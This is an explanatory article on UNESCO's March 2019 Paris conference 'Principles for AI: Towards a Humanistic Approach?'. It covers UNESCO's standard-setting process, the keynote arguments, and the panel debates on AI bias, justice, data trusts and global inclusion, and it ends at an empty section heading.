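# UNESCO's March 2019 Conference "Principles for AI: Towards a Humanistic Approach?"

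## Why UNESCO called a conference on AI principles

"Principles for AI: Towards a Humanistic Approach?" was a one-day global conference on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) held it at its Paris headquarters on 4 March 2019. Ministers, heads of international bodies, company executives, researchers and civil society groups discussed which principles should govern AI and who should write them. UNESCO described its aim as "human-centred" AI, meaning AI that serves human rights, dignity and choices. "Humanistic approach" in the title means the same thing.

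The conference matters in the history of AI governance mostly because of what followed it. In November 2019 UNESCO's member states commissioned a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and on 23 November 2021 they adopted it. The text is published as UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement on the Ethics* (2021), an announcement in India Education Diary, reports that 193 states adopted it and that UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, launched the project in 2018. The Paris conference therefore took place after the process had begun.

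### How UNESCO makes norms

The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), which dates from 1945 and which member states have often amended, gives UNESCO's General Conference the power to adopt conventions and recommendations. Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets in ordinary session every two years. The General Conference elects an Executive Board of 58 member states, which prepares the General Conference's agenda. It also appoints the Director-General, who heads the staff, on the Board's recommendation. Azoulay, a former French culture minister who became Director-General in 2017, could start a debate and propose an instrument, but only the member states could adopt one.

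The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST, its French acronym) advises UNESCO on ethics. In *COMEST*, the chemist Sydnes (2021) writes that the decision to create it was made in 1997, and that it has 18 appointed members from different professions and all parts of the world, plus ten from major international scientific organisations. On 7 May 1998, the Executive Board adopted UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), which make the commission responsible for advising UNESCO and other decision-makers and for detecting "early signs of risk situations". Its appointed members are independent experts, not delegates, so its reports do not commit governments to anything.

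UNESCO's formal texts, which it calls standard-setting instruments, differ in legal force. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority, and states do not ratify it. UNESCO's *Rules of Procedure concerning recommendations to Member States and international conventions* define a recommendation as a text in which the General Conference formulates principles and norms and "invites Member States to take whatever legislative or other steps may be required" to apply them in their own countries.

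A recommendation still places some duties on member states. They must submit the text to their competent authorities within a year of the close of the General Conference session, and later report to the Conference on what they have done. According to UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working paper for the experts who drafted the AI text, states usually report every four years. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* goes further and calls states "politically and morally obliged" to implement UNESCO's recommendations on education, although these are not legally binding.

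A declaration places fewer obligations on states than a convention or recommendation does. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' summary of a collection of UNESCO's instruments describes declarations as principles and norms "intended to inspire the action of Member States". The reporting rules cover only conventions and recommendations, so they do not require a state to account for ignoring a declaration.

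The same rules also set the timetable, which mattered for AI. A proposal for a new convention or recommendation can go on the General Conference's provisional agenda only if it comes with a preliminary study of its technical and legal aspects and the Executive Board has examined it at least ninety days before the session. The General Conference then decides, by simple majority, whether the subject needs international regulation and in which form, but it cannot vote on the text until its next ordinary session. The Director-General must send states a preliminary report at least fourteen months before that session, collect their comments, and send a final report with a draft at least seven months before it.

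The Board had to examine any proposal for the November 2019 session by August, and it was due to meet in April. If UNESCO had missed the November session, the earliest date for adoption would have slipped from 2021 to 2023. The procedure did not require a public conference, and the required study was ready without one. A press release of 6 March, which appears in UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance*, reported that a COMEST working group had finished this preliminary study and was recommending a standard-setting instrument. The conference could give that proposal publicity and allies.

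### UNESCO's claim to the subject

UNESCO bases its case for dealing with AI on its founding purpose of contributing to peace by promoting collaboration through education, science and culture. Its Constitution also lets it recommend international agreements that promote "the free flow of ideas by word and image". Azoulay applied this mandate to AI field by field in an essay for the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018). She wrote that AI was changing how people learn and how teachers train. Specialists were using it to reconstruct heritage sites from images, and UNESCO's own science programmes were using it in environmental and underwater research. In communication, it affected freedom of expression and access to information.

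UNESCO also had a less famous digital mandate. According to its 2020 working paper, the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN meeting held in two parts in 2003 and 2005, asked UNESCO to lead international work on the "ethical dimension of the information society", and the UN General Assembly confirmed the request in 2015. That year, UNESCO's member states endorsed four principles for the internet: human rights, openness, accessibility and multi-stakeholder participation, which means that companies, researchers and civil society help make the rules alongside governments.

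UNESCO also had a record in the ethics of science. It issued a recommendation on the status of scientific researchers in 1974 and set up an International Bioethics Committee in 1993. Azoulay cited as precedents the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) and the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights (2005). They are good evidence that UNESCO's members can agree on the ethics of a new technology. But declarations are the least demanding form of agreement, and a recommendation on AI would place greater demands on states than either of these did.

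The closest precedent on a similar subject was COMEST's report on robotics ethics, which the commission adopted in September 2017. UNESCO's *COMEST ziņojums par robotikas ētiku* (2017), the Latvian version, records that COMEST set up a working group on the topic in September 2015 and that the group met in Paris in May 2016 to agree on a structure. British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics* traces the idea to Pugwash, the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons, whose president is automatically a member of COMEST. That origin helps explain why so much of the report is about armed robots. The report strongly recommended that humans keep control over weapon systems and the use of force. Altiorem's *Report of COMEST on robotics ethics* notes that it also focuses on transport, surveillance and policing.

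COMEST distinguished deterministic robots, whose programs settle their behaviour in advance, from cognitive robots, which use AI to learn from experience and which nobody can fully predict. If a deterministic robot causes harm, investigators can in principle trace it to a design or an instruction, but when a robot has learned its behaviour, it is much less clear whether the designer, manufacturer, owner or user should be held responsible. Gènéthique's *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics* quotes COMEST's remark that such machines "blur the boundaries between human and machine". COMEST proposed a framework of values, including dignity, privacy and responsibility, with means of regulation ranging from professional codes to international conventions. Since the hard cases all came from the learning rather than the machinery, a study of AI itself was the natural next step.

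### The debates before Paris

UNESCO had been holding public discussions on AI for some months before the conference. In September 2018 it ran a roundtable at its headquarters. UNESCO in Australia's *Relive the AI Roundtable* advertised the event as a discussion of AI's "complexity and impact on our society". Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology and member of COMEST, moderated it.

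In an essay in the *UN Chronicle* dated 21 December 2018, Azoulay explicitly called for a global debate. Much of the essay consists of questions, including whether values can be programmed and by whom, who is accountable when a decision is fully automated, and how people can have a say in a technology that affects their lives. Azoulay argued that these questions should be answered globally because many bodies were already calling for an ethical framework with too little coordination, which could lead to a "pick-and-choose" approach to ethics. She promised a series of debates in several regions, including one in Paris in the first half of 2019.

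The essay said only that the dialogue "could eventually lead, with the agreement of Member States", to a set of key ethical principles. UNESCO's 2021 announcement says that Azoulay launched "an ambitious project" in 2018 to give the world an ethical framework, which makes the outcome look more certain than it did at the time.

The first of the regional debates was the Forum on Artificial Intelligence in Africa, which UNESCO and Mohammed VI Polytechnic University held in Benguérir on 12 and 13 December 2018. *UNESCO Forum in Morocco to Examine Artificial Intelligence Challenges* (Bazza, 2018) describes the town as "near Marrakech". Azoulay's essay places the forum in Marrakech itself, presumably because foreign readers would know that city. More than 200 people from the digital sector took part, according to Africanews' *UNESCO aims to strengthen deep learning in Africa* (2018).

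The forum dealt with Africa's place in AI as much as with ethics. UNESCO's announcement in ITEdgeNews mentioned applications already in use on the continent, such as school support by smartphone and the monitoring of newborns' breathing in maternity wards. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay cited an index of AI research in which Europe accounted for 28 per cent of AI papers in 2017, China 25 per cent and the United States 17 per cent, while Africa did not appear. The Cameroonian philosopher Ebenezer Njoh Mouelle told the audience that African governments invested too little in academic research on AI, and that the continent therefore had no say in the technology's future. In Africanews' *Focus Africa* (2018), Azoulay spoke about skills and how to train children, young adults and older people.

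AI4D's *Positive feedback to Network idea in Morocco* (2018) records that the forum produced an outcome statement. AI4D was a new project on AI for development. Davor Orlic of the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, one of the two people who presented it at Benguérir, was on a panel in Paris three months later.

On 22 January 2019 UNESCO held another debate at its headquarters, on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI* gives its English title as "Tech Futures: Hope or Fear?". The same press release presents the Benguérir forum, the January debate and the March conference as one series, with a further meeting on AI and education to follow in Beijing in May.

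### A crowded field

By then, many others were writing principles for AI. Companies including IBM, Facebook, Google and Amazon had taken up AI ethics about two years earlier, according to Gènéthique's *UNESCO promotes reflection on a “humanistic approach” to artificial intelligence* (2019). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, was preparing technical standards through its global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. France had an AI strategy report from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, had an expert group working on its own principles.

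Other international bodies were also working on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communication technology, had run a yearly summit called AI for Good since 2017. On 26 and 27 February, less than a week before the Paris conference, UNESCO officials attended a high-level conference in Helsinki on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. New City reported that Assistant Director-General Moez Chakchouk argued there for a multi-stakeholder approach.

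Principles for AI already existed, but UNESCO said that none had worldwide standing. In its description of a 2019 session in ITU's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence*, UNESCO wrote, "Today, no global ethical framework or principles for AI developments and applications exist", and called itself a "unique universal forum". The claim served UNESCO's own interest, but it was fair in one respect. A company's code covers only that company, and the OECD's members are a minority of the world's states, with none in Africa. Azoulay's essay asked that Africa take part in developing AI and not only in receiving it, which was hard to arrange in a body without African members.

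The worry about "pick-and-choose" ethics is a weaker argument for a UNESCO text. If many codes exist, a company or government can adopt whichever suits it and call that ethics. A global recommendation would give critics a common text to hold them to, but it would not stop the picking and choosing, because states may apply as much of a recommendation as they like and companies are not parties to it.

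### The format of the day

UNESCO organised the conference with the government of Japan, according to Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019). Japan later helped pay for drafting the recommendation. Anyone who registered could attend for free, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Conference*. In its advance notice, *Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), UNESCO promised dialogue on "AI principles and frameworks rooted in international cooperation", without specifying their legal form.

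The one-day conference opened Mobile Learning Week, UNESCO's yearly event on technology in education, which had run since 2011 according to WFEO's *Report on Mobile Learning Week 2019*. UNESCO's synthesis report on the week, *Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development* (2019), lists the conference on 4 March, a policy forum with workshops on 5 March, a symposium on 6–7 March and half a day of "strategy labs" on 8 March. Some listings, including Digital Watch's, give the conference dates as 4–5 March, which may include the policy forum on AI in education.

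Because the conference took place during Mobile Learning Week, its audience had a strong interest in schools and included a number of education ministers. Attendance at the conference itself is hard to establish because both available counts cover the whole week. The synthesis report counts more than 1,500 participants from around 140 countries. The South Asia Foundation's *Mme. France Marquet representative of SAF to UNESCO attended Mobile Learning Week* (2019) gives 2,100 registered participants from 130 countries, which may include people who signed up and did not come. The firm numbers for 4 March come from the programme, which had four keynote presentations and 37 panellists in four plenary sessions.

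## What the opening and keynote speakers argued

Azoulay, Angel Gurría (then Secretary-General of the OECD) and Tapiwa Chiwewe (a manager at IBM Research Africa) opened the conference. Three keynote talks followed, one given by two speakers. UNESCO and Digital Watch published summaries of the day, which paraphrase the speeches more than they quote them.

### Azoulay on principles and regulation

Azoulay compared AI with the advances of the Neolithic Age and the invention of printing. According to Digital Watch, she referred to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov to explain that robots fascinate us because they make us ask who we are and what we are capable of. This led to her main claim that the issues AI raises "are not technological" but "concern our own humanity".

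The claim makes more sense if it is about who should decide. Taken literally, it is too strong, because bias and transparency, both on her list of issues, are partly technical problems. Scientists define the technical pathways, she said, but all of humanity has to determine how to use AI for the common good. She added that data represent choices people have made. People make those choices early, when they select the data for a system, so she wanted the discussion to happen before the technology developed too far.

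Azoulay also said that it might be too early to regulate AI, but she called the time "more than ripe" for ethical principles and wanted a multilateral framework soon. *Data Trusts*, a white paper by the Canadian AI company Element AI and the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes the problem behind both positions. Governments can still steer a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, companies have invested in it and regulation is harder. The policy scholar Daniel Munro calls this a case of the Collingridge dilemma.

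Azoulay could hold both views because principles require less foresight than regulation. A regulator has to decide which systems a rule covers, what their makers must do and who checks compliance. A principle such as "people should be able to learn why a system decided against them" requires no forecast of how the system will work, and lawmakers can build on it later. But a principle broad enough to still apply after any technical change may prohibit very little, and companies keep investing in the meantime. Her position also suited UNESCO, which can adopt principles but cannot regulate companies. She announced that COMEST's preliminary study was ready for member states to work from.

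### Gurría and the OECD's parallel work

Gurría wanted to make AI "less artificial and more intelligent", a line he had already used in Barcelona on 25 February, in a speech the OECD published as *Remarks by Angel Gurría* (2019). His main worry was that AI would codify existing human biases, and he pointed to automated discrimination in hiring and criminal justice. A program that learns from a company's past hiring will tend to repeat it, including any preference for men, and applicants may find its decisions harder to challenge because they look neutral. In Barcelona he had also mentioned loan approvals and cited an estimate that 14 per cent of jobs in OECD countries were at high risk of automation and another 32 per cent at risk of significant change.

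He also complained in Paris that there were already several sets of AI principles, "which is confusing for all" in UNESCO's paraphrase. He argued that since no country or organisation had the whole truth, each should work in its own field, and they could later consolidate their knowledge into common principles, norms and rules. It was not quite clear who would do this. Gurría described a planned OECD observatory that would keep the work of the OECD, UNESCO, the European Union and others consistent. But Gènéthique, summarising a report in Le Figaro, reported that he stressed UNESCO's essential role in coordinating the discussions.

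The OECD finished its own text without waiting for this consolidation. Gurría had said in Barcelona that its expert group had agreed on values and policies in Dubai a few days before. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group had over 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. An OECD committee approved the draft on 14–15 March, ten days after the Paris conference, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. Its five principles cover growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Gurría had listed nearly the same topics in Paris.

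The OECD text was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Like UNESCO's recommendations, it is not legally binding, though the OECD describes it as a political commitment. The first 42 signatories, none of them African, were the 36 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and South Africa, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and again in 2024, when it expanded the text to cover misinformation, deliberate misuse and the ability to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. By then the text had 47 adherents, including the EU, according to the OECD (2024).

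Gurría's observatory opened on 27 February 2020 as the OECD AI Policy Observatory, a website with a database of national AI policies. By May 2023, governments had reported more than 1,000 initiatives to it from over 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. Governments can use it to compare their policies, but it has no power to make them consistent.

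The third project he described, a Franco-Canadian "International Study Group" on AI, took longer and changed its name twice. Canada's Prime Minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's President, Emmanuel Macron, committed to the group in June 2018, according to CIFAR's *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018). By December 2018 they were calling it the International Panel on AI. United Nations University's *AI Global Governance* says they modelled it on the UN's climate panel, which assesses research so that governments can negotiate from shared facts. Its mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was to write assessments at its members' request and find gaps in other bodies' work.

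G7 leaders acknowledged the plan in August 2019 under the name Global Partnership on AI, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Fourteen countries and the EU founded it on 15 June 2020. Their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Government, 2020) emphasises research and practical projects to "bridge the gap between theory and practice", so the partnership became less like the climate panel than its sponsors had first intended. UNESCO joined its council as an observer that December, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*.

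The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat, and in 2024 the two combined their work on AI. This brought all three of Gurría's projects to the OECD and achieved some of the consolidation he had hoped for, although the OECD does not have worldwide membership.

### Chiwewe and Villani on what AI could do

Chiwewe, whose task was to explain the technology, said that the main techniques, including neural networks, were decades old and had suddenly succeeded because of huge increases in data and computing power. He expected the world to hold 165 zettabytes of data by 2025 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). The successes so far, such as recognising images and transcribing speech, were what he called narrow AI, in which a system learns one kind of task from a large amount of data. Broad AI, which he thought was becoming possible, would learn and reason across several tasks and subjects and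 need much less data.

He said IBM aimed to augment human intelligence, not replace it. People and machines should do better together, because people are good at common sense, value judgements and directing their own learning, while machines are good at large-scale mathematics, finding patterns and statistical reasoning. This argument is reasonable for narrow AI but weaker for the broad AI he also discussed, because a machine that reasons across many subjects starts to take over the human role.

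Chiwewe argued that people would need to trust AI, and listed IBM's five areas of ethical focus: accountability, value alignment (building systems that follow the values of the people they serve), explainability, fairness and user data rights. Three of these are also in the OECD's principles, so IBM and governments disagreed little about the wording, though a company can change its own list at any time.

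Villani gave the first keynote. When he was a mathematics student, people told him that AI had no future. Early researchers had wanted to understand and reproduce human intelligence, but the field became so successful only when it turned to statistics and specific tasks. Algorithms could now beat people at chess and Go, he said, but they still "understood" less than a small child. He was describing the AI of 2019. By late 2026, AI models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

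Villani built his advice around three words. "Experimentation" meant funding research institutions, because nobody knew in advance which approaches would work. "Sharing" meant legal frameworks and international collaboration that would let people exchange ideas, data and results and trust one another. "Sovereignty" meant both that people should keep control over algorithms and that states should not become dependent in the competition to develop AI, according to UNESCO's press release, which appears in Speech Technology's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence Urge Rights-based Governance*. Digital Watch mentions only the sovereignty of human beings. UNESCO's synthesis report covers only the second meaning, reporting that Villani warned against a new cold war over AI and robots, with the European Union squeezed between two powerful players (presumably the United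 States and China).

Sharing data is in tension with sovereignty. If Europe shares its data with everyone, the foreign companies that Villani feared may be best able to use it. Sharing mainly within Europe would avoid this but add to the rivalry between blocs. Villani raised a similar difficulty when he asked how to share data without endangering safety and privacy.

Villani ended by saying, "The danger is not AI. It is us," and warned that too much caution would delay "spectacular benefits". The press release includes only a version of the first remark, about failing to rise to the challenge. Leaving out his warning about caution makes him sound more worried about AI than he was.

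### Sambuli and Dawson on data trustees

Nanjira Sambuli of the World Wide Web Foundation and Philip Dawson of Element AI gave a joint keynote. They asked whether people should be talking about "inclusivity in AI" or about an inclusive society. Around half the world's population had no internet access, many of them women. People without access can hardly benefit from AI services and leave few traces in the data AI systems learn from, problems that better system design alone cannot fix.

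They also suggested boards of data trustees, who would help develop and then apply ethical data practices, on the basis of consent. Dawson's employer, Element AI, was already working on the idea. It had held a workshop on data trusts with Nesta in December 2018, and the two published their white paper on 14 March, as Element AI (2019) announced. In it, Element AI and Nesta argue that individual consent does not work well. They cite an estimate that reading the privacy policies of every website one visits would take 244 hours a year. A user who dislikes a policy can only go elsewhere, if an alternative exists.

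A data trust applies an old legal device to this problem. In an ordinary trust, a "settlor" hands an asset to a trustee, who manages it for the "beneficiaries" under a written charter. Suppose 10,000 people with diabetes wear sensors that record their blood sugar, and the manufacturer stores the readings. In the version that the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence propose, the wearers would pool their rights over the readings in a trust, making them both settlors and beneficiaries. Their charter might allow diabetes research and forbid any use in insurance or advertising.

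A software company now wants to use the readings to train a program that warns of dangerously low blood sugar. It applies to the trustee, which checks the purpose against the charter and grants a licence on conditions, such as removing names and not passing the data on. If the company later sells risk scores to an insurer, the trustee can demand that it erase the readings and can take it to court. The trustee owes the members loyalty, prudence and diligence, and if they allege harm, it must show that it acted in their best interests. It also has bargaining power because, if the manufacturer worsens its terms, it can use the members' right to move their data and take all 10,000 records to a competitor. This is a much more serious threat than one customer leaving.

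So people consent once, to a charter and a trustee, instead of to every company. But erasing the readings does not remove what a program has already learned from them, and Element AI and Nesta note that EU law only partly supports the power to compel erasure. They also ask who would pay for damages, and what happens to data with a shared origin when one member leaves. Element AI's later GISWatch article, *Towards data governance that empowers the public* (2019), adds that it is unclear whether property law or contract law would let people pool their data rights at all, and that large trusts could become oligopolies. A trust also does little for the offline half of the world that Sambuli and Dawson started from, since those people have little data to pool.

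The idea of data trusts spread quickly among governments, although they mostly valued it as a way to share data. In its 2019 text, the OECD asked governments to consider data trusts, and the G20's digital ministers adopted this recommendation in June. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2025) describes a later Global Partnership on AI project to support the creation of real trusts. CEIMIA's *Data for Artificial Intelligence* reports follow-up work on data about migration caused by climate change.

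Sambuli and Dawson also insisted that AI is not a moral actor and that humans must keep moral agency. This bears on COMEST's earlier question about robots that learn, because designers and owners can more easily avoid responsibility if people treat the machine as if it had made the decision.

### Goddard on machines that decide

Marcus Goddard came from Netexplo, an organisation that reviews more than 2,000 digital innovations a year through a network of nineteen universities. He described two trends. "Zero Interface" is technology so pervasive that its users hardly notice it. One system he mentioned tracks the voices and typing patterns of investment traders to predict burnout. "Decision 0" is technology that makes decisions autonomously. His example was a prosthetic hand with a built-in camera, in which AI uses the camera's images to adjust the hand's actions.

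Goddard presented these as improvements, as long as people put the technology in context and think of it as "augmented" intelligence. The hand fits that description well, because the wearer still decides what to pick up. The burnout monitor is a harder case, because its predictions may protect the trader's health if they go to the trader, but the system is surveillance if they go to the employer. An invisible interface makes that surveillance difficult to notice or refuse.

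### How soon, and by whom

Azoulay and Villani were furthest apart on timing. She wanted ethical principles defined now. Villani wrote, in a remark that Gènéthique quotes, that the goal should not be "to hastily establish standards" but to open up the debate and look for common values. Their disagreement was limited, since Azoulay did not want early regulation either and UNESCO's procedure would take at least two more years of consultation. Gurría was willing to wait for global rules, although his own organisation was days from approving a draft. Chiwewe treated ethics as a condition for trust in AI and described what IBM had already adopted. Sambuli and Dawson asked for more discussion of ethics, but their trustees could start work without waiting for a global agreement. Goddard offered no timetable for rules.

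The speakers differed more on who should write the rules. Azoulay wanted a worldwide debate that included more than technical experts, with UNESCO helping to lead it. Gurría preferred to let each organisation work in its own field, which favoured whichever finished first, and in 2019 that was the OECD. Villani wanted governments to create the legal conditions for sharing, while Chiwewe gave the example of a code that a company had written for itself. None of them called for a binding treaty on AI, though binding rules came up in the panels. Sambuli and Dawson's proposal would have given the public the most power. In a bottom-up trust, people would set the terms for their own data and could enforce them against a trustee in court.

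## What the panels debated and what was declared

Four plenary sessions followed the keynotes. The first covered the challenges and opportunities of AI. The second, "The universality of AI?", had one panel on a global approach and another on a multi-stakeholder approach. The third dealt with human-centred, ethical AI and the fourth with international cooperation. UNESCO counts 37 panellists in its synthesis report but names only 33, plus students from Sciences Po in Paris who moderated the last session. Digital Watch adds Davor Orlic of the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, who took notes for the synthesis report but does not appear in its lists.

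It is often hard to tell who said what. The synthesis report merges each panel into one summary and attributes almost none of the points to individual speakers. Digital Watch names the speakers, but only for the first two plenaries. UNESCO and the Council of Europe each published one speaker's remarks from the fourth. The third panel included Osamu Sudo, who chaired Japan's council on principles for human-centric AI, and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in China, but their individual arguments do not seem to have been published.

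### Bias and the claim that AI is neutral

In the first plenary, speakers discussed image-recognition software that, according to UNESCO's summary, recognised only Western-style weddings with white bridal dresses. *Design AI so that it's fair* (Zou and Schiebinger, 2018) had given a similar example, in which software labelled a US bride in white "bride" and "wedding" but a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume".

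The example came from research at Google. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures that many researchers use to train image software. Of the pictures whose origin they could identify, about 45 per cent came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. They then asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures online from communities they identified with, and ran these pictures through software trained on ImageNet. The software was far less likely to recognise the Indian bridegrooms, and tended to label them as chain mail, a kind of armour.

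UNESCO's "only" is too strong, because Shankar and colleagues found that the software recognized American bridegrooms with high confidence and Ethiopian and Pakistani ones erratically, so it got some of the latter right. But their test may have missed the worst cases, because the people in Hyderabad used web search, which relies partly on image-recognition software.

Developers can easily overlook this kind of failure. Suppose 95 of every 100 wedding photographs in a collection show white dresses. A program that treats a white dress as the sign of a wedding will recognise those 95 and miss the other five. If the developer tests it on a random sample of the same collection, it will score about 95 per cent, which looks like success. Zou and Schiebinger describe a case with higher stakes, a program that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Fewer than 5 per cent of its training images showed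 dark-skinned people, and its developers had not tested it on them.

The problem persisted in later systems. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, tested models that interpret pictures and text. The models identified well-known Western festivals but struggled with less represented ones, and sometimes mistook fire emergencies for celebrations. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) cites a test of 19,682 cultural concepts from 188 countries, in which models did better on Western concepts than on African and Asian ones. Models released since may do better.

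Katsumi Emura, chief technology officer of the Japanese electronics company NEC, told the second plenary that technology and AI are neutral and that the ethical questions lie in their design. This is mostly compatible with the statement in UNESCO's press release that "data is not neutral". A learning method will adapt to pictures of Indian weddings as readily as to American ones. People introduce the bias when they choose the data, set the program's goal and decide where to use it. UNESCO summarized the neutrality claim in much the same way.

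However, nobody uses a learning method without data and a goal. Zou and Schiebinger point out that the usual goal, the highest overall accuracy, favours whichever group is most common in the data. A developer who accepts this default may never notice that it is a choice. So Emura's claim is reasonable about methods but misleading about finished products, which are what people encounter. As remedies, the panels called for more representative data and more engineers from diverse backgrounds. Zou and Schiebinger would also change the goal, so that a program has to perform comparably well for different groups.

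The panels also discussed whether AI causes inequality or reflects it. Digital Watch paraphrases Hawa Ba, who headed the Senegal office of the Open Society Initiative for West Africa, as blaming the world's inequalities on biases in AI. The paraphrase probably condenses what she said, since most of those inequalities are much older than AI. In *(Re)Construire la confiance dans les technologies*, a talk given two months after the conference, Azoulay (2019) said that discrimination and abuse of power existed before the technology, but that it could make them worse. Zou and Schiebinger show how this can happen. Google Translate often turned Spanish phrases about women into "he said" because English texts contained about twice as many masculine pronouns as feminine ones. Each such mistake that reached the web added to the imbalance that later systems might learn from.

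### Efficiency and justice

Bunmi Banjo, managing director of Kuvora, warned the first plenary about an "efficiency trap", which UNESCO explained in two different ways. In the press release, the trap is pursuing efficiency without considering what is just and fair, even though today's decisions will affect people for decades. In the synthesis report, which does not name Banjo at that point, the trap is that greater efficiency leads only to greater consumption.

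The second meaning is an old idea in economics. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power had more uses. Similarly, if a company halves the electricity needed for each AI answer and people request three times as many answers, total consumption rises by half. This problem is separate from injustice, since even a perfectly fair system could increase consumption.

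The panel's main example of efficiency conflicting with justice was the courts. UNESCO's summary warns that in some places AI already helps decide how long people spend in prison and when authorities take children from their families. It says that this may be efficient but undermines the function of the law if there is no proper human oversight. Marija Manojlovic of the Global Partnership to End Violence Against Children said that the data behind such decisions perpetuate discrimination.

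Nicolas Economou, head of the legal technology company H5, thought AI could advance the values of the law in certain areas. He argued for an "institutionalist" approach, in which people govern AI through institutions that already have agreed principles, as the law does, and work out how those principles apply to the technology. He also said it was extremely hard to discuss AI governance in the abstract.

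His point about particular areas is a good one. If software searches a million documents for evidence, lawyers can read a sample of what it rejected and estimate how much it missed. Nobody can check a prison sentence this way, because there is no independent record of the correct length. A defendant also needs to be given reasons in order to appeal. The best argument for software in sentencing is that judges are inconsistent and have their own biases, while a program can at least apply the same rule to everyone. But if the rule comes from biased records, the program applies that bias to everyone, and a judge who sees only a risk score can do little to correct it.

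The panel also discussed protecting children from violence, where speed is plainly valuable. Manojlovic's organisation had developed an AI tool that helps police identify children suffering violence, and police in thirty countries had used it. Such violence spreads and clusters like an epidemic, according to UNESCO's summary, so researchers might also track it with data on people's movements. Such tracking could bring help sooner, but it would mean monitoring many families nobody suspects of anything.

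### What a global approach would need

Abdoulaye Baniré Diallo, a professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal, wanted rich and poor countries to have equal access to AI, and help with education to make that possible. The panel noted that many developing countries still lacked the basic technology. Omar Bin Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, also called inclusion the biggest challenge. His government was attracting experts, using AI in areas such as health care and tourism, and planning to export its expertise, an approach few poor countries could afford to copy.

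Raja Chatila, a professor of AI and robotics at Sorbonne University, presented the IEEE's work on standards for building ethics into products at the design stage. This helps countries without a capable regulator, since the safeguards come with the product. Designing a system to record its decisions is also usually easier than reconstructing them after an accident.

The people who write a standard settle some questions of value for everyone else. For example, a standard might require software to be equally accurate for different groups. An American engineer would probably think to test it by race but might not think of caste, which matters in India. UNESCO's summary therefore calls for both universal and contextual expertise. Miguel Luengo-Oroz of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation initiative, wanted AI experts to work with people from other fields and from around the world, and proposed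 solidarity as the guiding principle.

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, chose "pluralism" and "social contract" as his key terms. Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, stressed human rights and deeper education about governance. Their positions can be combined if human rights are the minimum everywhere and each society makes its own choices beyond that. Governments would still disagree about how far rights such as privacy and free expression extend.

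The panel on the multi-stakeholder approach then discussed who gets heard. According to UNESCO's summary, some companies and public bodies have more voice because they effectively own the data, and private interests do not always match society's needs. For example, a regulator who wants to know how a hiring program treats women needs the company's records, and the company may be able to choose what to show. Researchers without similar data also cannot easily build an alternative or test the company's claims.

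Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, the OECD's Deputy Secretary-General, wanted philosophers and psychologists to join the engineers. François Taddei, who directed the Center for Interdisciplinary Research in Paris, called for experiments and collective intelligence, and UNESCO's summary recommends Wikipedia as a model. Wikipedia is open to almost anyone with an internet connection, but Zou and Schiebinger report that fewer than 18 per cent of its biographies were about women.

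Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group that works in Latin America, said in its *Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance* (2026) that it had seen a "prominent lack of participation" by poorer countries and civil society since it joined these discussions in 2019. It blamed the corporate interests of a few countries.

### Binding or voluntary rules

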